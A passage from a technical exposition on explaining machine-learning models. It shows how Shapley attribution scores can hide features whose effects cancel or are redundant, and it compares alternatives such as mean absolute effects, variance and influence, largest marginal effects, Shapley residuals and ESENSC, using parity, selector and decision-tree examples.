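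They argue that the network learns these interactions weakly because possible contexts of middle size far outnumber very small or very large ones, and the training signals from so many contexts are inconsistent and largely cancel. The strength predicted by their theory closely matched the measured curves, but only after they replaced the number of features with a much smaller effective number. They could also change the pattern by adding training objectives. Networks that relied more on small contexts generalized better, while those that relied more on large contexts fitted the training data better.

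Taking the absolute value separately at each context size reveals cancellation between sizes. In three-input parity, a pair's second difference is −2 when the third feature is absent and +2 when it is present, so the strength is 2 at both context sizes, although the Shapley interaction index is 0. But second differences with opposite signs in different contexts of the same size still cancel, because they are combined before the absolute value is taken.

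A low strength at middle context sizes could thus mean that the interactions there are weak, or that they are strong but vary in sign. Deng and colleagues say that the joint effect of a pair fluctuates strongly in middle-sized contexts. Their predicted strength also contains the factor 1/√u, where u is the number of possible contexts, and the average of u independent effects with random signs shrinks by the same factor. Taking absolute values before averaging over contexts would help separate the two explanations.

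The falling side of the U, from small to middle-sized contexts, means that at least some pairs belong to groups with dividends of both signs. A pair's average second difference is a weighted sum of the dividends of the groups that contain it. As the context grows, no dividend's weight falls, because a larger random context is at least as likely to contain the rest of the group. If all of a pair's dividends had the same sign, its interaction strength could therefore only rise or stay the same.

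This is evidence of opposite-sign dividends in many kinds of trained network, but not necessarily of features with opposite effects, because redundant features produce the same drop. If several features are copies of one signal, the second difference for a pair of them is −1 when no other copy is present and 0 otherwise, even though adding a copy never lowers the output.

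## Reporting how a feature's effect varies between coalitions

Order totals and pairwise scores can still hide a feature whose effects cancel within them. A more direct approach is to report how widely the feature's marginal effects spread around their average, the Shapley score.

### Averaging the effects without their signs

The simplest summary keeps the Shapley weights but ignores the sign of each effect:

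Mean absolute effect(i) = Σ [weight of S] · |v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)|, summed over all S without i.

Every weight is positive, so the mean absolute effect is zero only for a null feature. Liu (2020), in *Absolute Shapley Value*, proposed this average for valuing training examples, arguing that an example with a large effect matters whether it raises or lowers the model's accuracy.

Liu's evidence is a small test on iris measurements. Liu trained one classifier on the 35 flowers with the highest scores and another on the 35 with the lowest. With logistic regression and ordinary Shapley scores, both reached 100% accuracy, so the ranking didn't separate useful flowers from useless ones. With absolute effects, the accuracies were 100% and 60%. A version that replaced negative effects with zero did almost as well, at 100% and 63.33%. The accuracies are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests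 a test set of 30 flowers, so the gap between 60% and 63.33% is probably a single flower. The test supports removing the cancellation but can't show whether negative effects should count.

We can keep the direction of the effects by averaging the positive and negative ones separately, counting effects of the opposite sign as zero in each average. The two averages add up to the Shapley score, and subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives the mean absolute effect. The table shows these values for one feature in each of four familiar models, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros.

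| Model | Shapley score | Positive part | Negative part | Mean absolute effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input exclusive-or | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-input parity | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Selector, selecting feature | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "Or" of ten copies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The negative part is zero exactly when the feature never lowers the output, as with the ten copies. The negative share of the dividends can't show this, since it is −51.1 for each copy.

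Neither part can exceed the feature's largest effect, so these summaries don't inflate as absolute dividend sums do. In ten-input parity, the parts are +1/2 and −1/2, while the dividend shares are about +1,476 and −1,476. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every effect but doesn't change the mean absolute effect. Measurement noise also inflates the mean absolute effect much less than the absolute dividend sum. If each output has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, a null feature among ten has an expected mean absolute effect of about 1.13s and an expected absolute dividend sum of 537s.

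The mean absolute effect also reveals feature 1 of x₁(x₂ − x₃)(x₄ − x₅), which every pairwise score missed. This feature changes the output by 1 in four coalitions of two features, each weighted 1/30, so its mean absolute effect is 2/15.

Taking absolute values loses two properties of the Shapley score. The result doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and the features' results no longer add up to the output change. In exclusive-or, they add up to 2, although the output change is 0. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately keeps both properties but requires two numbers per feature.

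Averaging absolute effects stops opposite signs from cancelling, but redundant features still get low scores. Each of the ten copies has a mean absolute effect of 0.1, below an eleventh input that always contributes 0.15. Squaring the effects before averaging gives large ones more weight. With Shapley weights, the square root of the mean squared effect is about 0.32 for each copy and 0.15 for the eleventh input, so the copies now rank higher.

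### Squared effects, variance and influence

Squared effects also give an exact account of what a single score omits. Let D be the feature's marginal effect on a random coalition of the other features, with all coalitions equally likely. The mean of D is the Banzhaf score B. The variance is the mean of (D − B)², and expanding the square gives

variance of D = mean of D² − 2B · (mean of D) + B² = mean of D² − B².

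Therefore

mean squared effect = (Banzhaf score)² + variance of the effect over coalitions.

The same identity holds for Shapley weights and the Shapley score. If the score is zero, the whole mean squared effect is variance.

| Model and feature | Banzhaf score | Mean squared effect | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, feature 1 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Two-input exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-input parity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
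| Selector, selecting feature | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Or" of ten copies | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the first model, feature 1 has effects of 3 and 5, so its score of 4 describes both fairly well. In the next three models, the score describes none of the feature's effects, and only the variance is informative.

Mathematicians who study Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs each take two values, have long called an input's mean squared effect its influence. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021) defines influence as the probability that flipping the input changes the output when all the inputs are random. *Proving the optimality of the product construction for the intersection--union problem* (2026) gives an equivalent definition for outputs of 0 and 1, the mean squared change in output. The two are equal because each change is −1, 0 or 1, so its square is 1 when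 the output changes and 0 otherwise.

O'Donnell also writes influence as a sum of squares, whose terms can't cancel. When each input and output is represented by +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, the function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, with one weight, called a Fourier coefficient, for each group of inputs. The influence of input i is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the groups that contain i. The first-order coefficient, for the group {i} alone, is the Banzhaf score of i in the corresponding 0/1 model. By the identity above, the squared coefficients of the larger groups containing i therefore add up to the variance.

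Parity has only one nonzero coefficient, which has size 1 and belongs to the group of all inputs. With two or more inputs, every first-order coefficient is 0, but every input's influence is 1, the largest possible value. With ten inputs, parity has 1,023 nonzero dividends.

The Banzhaf score and the influence together determine how often a feature raises and lowers a 0/1 output. The score is the proportion of coalitions in which the feature raises the output minus the proportion in which it lowers it, and the influence is the sum of the two proportions. For the selecting feature, a score of 0 and an influence of 1/2 mean that it raises the output in a quarter of the coalitions and lowers it in another quarter. An exercise in O'Donnell gives the general result that the size of the first-order coefficient never exceeds the influence, and equals it only if the input's effect never changes sign.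 Another exercise shows that no input's effect changes sign in models that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold, so this cancellation requires a more complicated model.

The influences of all the inputs add up to the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone. This total is 10 for ten-input parity and about 0.02 for the "or" of ten copies. It measures the model's sensitivity and has no fixed relation to the output change that Shapley scores divide among the inputs.

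*Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) uses "Shapley value" for a different quantity, an influence under a particular distribution of inputs. This influence equals the usual Shapley score for increasing functions, where raising an input never lowers the output. For exclusive-or, it is 1, while the usual score is 0.

### The largest effect

Reporting only a feature's largest effect in any coalition can undo dilution as well as cancellation. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* for scientists who want to know which variables carry information about a disease, such as the activity of certain genes. They define a coalition's value as how well its features can predict the outcome, so no marginal effect is negative.

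The rule that a feature's importance equals its largest marginal effect follows from three requirements. A feature's importance must be at least its left-out effect. Deleting other features from the dataset must never increase it. It must also be the smallest number that meets the first two requirements. For any coalition S without i, deleting every feature outside S except i leaves a smaller game in which the left-out effect of i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The importance of i in that game is at least this much, and by the second requirement its importance in the full game can't be lower. The importance of i is therefore at least as large as each of its marginal effects, and the third requirement makes it equal to the largest.

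When the game comes from a model's output, effects can be negative, so we have to take the largest absolute value. The argument still works if the first requirement refers to the absolute value of the left-out effect.

Catav and colleagues show the advantage with an outcome that is 1 when feature 1 is 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3 is too. They measure predictive value in bits of information. The Shapley scores of the three features are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After adding three duplicates of feature 1, the original and its duplicates score 0.15 each and features 2 and 3 score 0.18 each, so the most informative feature ranks last. Adding the duplicates leaves the largest effects of features 1, 2 and 3 unchanged at 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. These three effects add up to 1.25 bits, although all the features together provide only 0.95.

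The largest effect has the weakness of depending on only one coalition. In the 21-player database that Reshef and colleagues construct, one player changes the answer in only one of about a million coalitions. Its largest effect is 1, the same as for an exclusive-or feature that changes the output in every coalition. If the deciding coalition corresponds to an unrealistic input, the largest effect may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in practice. Catav and colleagues suggest looking at the coalition itself, which is a context in which the feature matters. For the selecting feature, reporting "+1 when only feature 2 is present" and "−1 when only feature 3 is present" is much more informative than reporting 1.

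The largest effect is also hard to estimate. As Catav and colleagues note, sampling can only give a lower bound on it. If we drew 1,000 random orders of arrival for the 21-player game, the chance of seeing that player's one effect would be about 1 in 3,900.

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) criticizes the rule on other grounds. It proves that the rule can't be consistent between single cases and a whole dataset, because the largest effect in the averaged game can differ from the average of the largest effects in each case. For example, two features might form an "or" in one case and an "and" in another. Feature 1's effects without and with feature 2 are then 1 and 0 in the first case and 0 and 1 in the second, so its largest effect is 1 in both. In the averaged game, both effects are 1/2, so the largest is also 1/2. Mean absolute effects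 have a similar problem, because effects of opposite sign in different cases can cancel when we average the games first. Anyone who reports either summary for a dataset therefore has to say whether they averaged over cases before or after computing it.

Harel and colleagues also describe how an unrelated feature can seem important. Suppose that smoking causes cancer and makes people chew more gum, and that doctors recommend gum for earache, which is unrelated to cancer. Someone who chews gum without having an earache is more likely to smoke, so earache helps to predict cancer once we know who chews gum, and its largest effect is positive. Treating earache as important for this reason is a mistake if we are looking for causes of cancer, but not if we are explaining a model that uses earache in its predictions.

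Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, raise the same objection and add two more. The rule requires training a new model for each of exponentially many feature sets, and it underrates correlated features that interact. Their alternative first removes from the other features any information they share with the feature of interest, then measures once how much that feature adds. Explaining one fixed model requires no retraining, but the number of coalitions is still exponential.

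### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures how far a feature's effect is from being the same in every coalition. It represents the coalitions as the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature and is labelled with the marginal effect of adding that feature.

1. Keep the effects on the edges that add feature i, and set all the other edges to 0.
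2. Find the game whose marginal effects, over all the edges, come closest to these numbers by least squares. Its value for the full set of features is the Shapley score of feature i.
3. Subtract that game's effects from the numbers in step 1. What remains is the residual, with one entry per edge.

The residual, like the variance of feature i's effects, is zero exactly when the feature has the same effect in every coalition.

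The paper's main example compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent with mean zero and the baseline is the average output. All three features score 1 in both models. Their mean absolute effects are also 1, because no feature has a negative effect in either model. But in the second model, features 2 and 3 each have an effect of 0 without the other and 2 with it. Only these two features have nonzero residuals. The method also works for groups of features. The pair {2, 3} has a residual of zero, which shows that features 2 and 3 interact only with each other.

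As a second example, suppose an admissions model outputs g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for women, d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other, and a positive output means admission. A woman applying to the first department gets an output of 0 and is rejected. If both variables average zero, her gender and department both have Shapley scores of 0. But gender has an effect of +1 alone and −1 once the department is known, the same effects as in exclusive-or.

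Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a small trained decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. The average prediction is 0.24. For one input, it rises to 0.40 when we know only the light level and to 0.25 when we know only the hour, but falls to 0.01 when we know both.

| Feature | Effect alone | Effect when the other is known | Shapley score | Mean absolute effect |
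|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | +0.16 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Hour | +0.01 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 0.20 |

The hour's score is almost five times light's, although the two features change the prediction by the same average amount. This is good evidence that cancellation can hide a feature in an ordinary model with only two inputs, but it comes from one region of one dataset.

A large residual doesn't prove that effects have cancelled, because redundant features have large residuals too. We can divide the length of a feature's residual by the length of the list of its marginal effects. The square of this ratio is the average of 1 − 1/|S| over the groups S that contain the feature, weighted by their squared Fourier coefficients. The ratio is 0.71 for exclusive-or and for the selecting feature, but 0.89 for one of ten copies, even though a copy never lowers the output. The variance has the same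 limitation, so we need the negative part to distinguish cancellation from redundancy.

Kumar and colleagues present residuals as a warning to attach to a Shapley score, not as a measure of importance. They acknowledge that practitioners may find residuals hard to interpret. Calculating residuals exactly requires the value of every coalition, which limits the calculation to about 20 to 30 features.

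### Alone and left-out effects as a cheap report

With two features, the alone and left-out effects are a feature's only marginal effects. With more features they are only a small sample, but calculating them for all n features takes only 2n + 2 coalition values, or 42 for twenty features. Mohammadi prints the two effects side by side for each part of a prompt. Doing the same for two-input exclusive-or shows that both features matter.

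Averaging a feature's alone and left-out effects hides those features again. Hiraki and colleagues do this in ESENSC, their fast alternative to SHAP. ESENSC first gives each feature the average of its two effects, then divides the rest of the output change equally among the features for which at least one of those effects is nonzero. In exclusive-or, each average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and nothing is left to divide, so both features score 0. Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC gives exactly the Shapley scores whenever no dividend has an order above two, so in those games it also gives 0 to every feature whose Shapley score cancels to 0.

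The selecting feature also scores 0, because the rule assigns 0 to any feature that has an effect neither when added by itself nor when removed from the full set. Hiraki and colleagues say they accept this to save computation, not because such features should score 0. They also warn that the rule may underrepresent interactions in coalitions of intermediate size.

The rule can even give a feature a score of 0 when its Shapley score isn't 0. Take the model x₁x₂(1 − x₃) at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Features 1 and 2 raise the output together unless feature 3 is present. Adding either one alone, or removing it from the full set, doesn't change the output, so both score 0. For feature 3, these two effects average −1/2, and it receives the entire remainder of +1/2, so it also scores 0. The Shapley scores are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. In an example from Hiraki and colleagues, the rule gives a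 score of −0.05 to a feature that never lowers the output.

In tests on house prices and credit data, ESENSC agreed closely with exact Shapley scores while needing far fewer model runs. These results strongly support using it as a fast approximation. But because it agrees so closely with Shapley scores, we shouldn't expect it to find features that they hide.

Reporting the alone and left-out effects separately is better, but it still misses the selecting feature. Adding the coalition value of every pair gives each feature's effect when it joins any one other feature, and takes another 190 values for twenty features. This reveals the selecting feature's +1 and −1, but not the effect of feature 1 in x₁(x₂ − x₃)(x₄ − x₅), which is zero until two other features are present.

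### The spread from sampled orders

Like the means by coalition size, these summaries need no extra model runs when software estimates Shapley scores from random orders of arrival. The standard algorithm, which Liu sets out step by step, adds every marginal effect to one running total per feature. We can instead keep separate totals for positive effects, negative effects and squared effects. For the selecting feature, 600 orders would give about 100 effects of +1, 100 of −1 and 400 of 0. The average would be close to 0, but the positive and negative totals, about 100 and −100, would show that the feature matters. Methods that fit a regression to separate coalitions, such as KernelSHAP, don't provide these summaries directly, because they don't usually run the same coalition with and without a given feature.

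If a published score comes with a standard error, readers may be able to recover the spread of the feature's effects. When the estimate averages m independent orders, its standard error is the standard deviation of the effects divided by √m, so multiplying by √m gives the standard deviation. The price "$350" in Mohammadi's flight question had a score of −0.03 with a standard error of 0.02 from 1,000 orders, so its effects had a standard deviation of about 0.6, some 20 times the size of the score.
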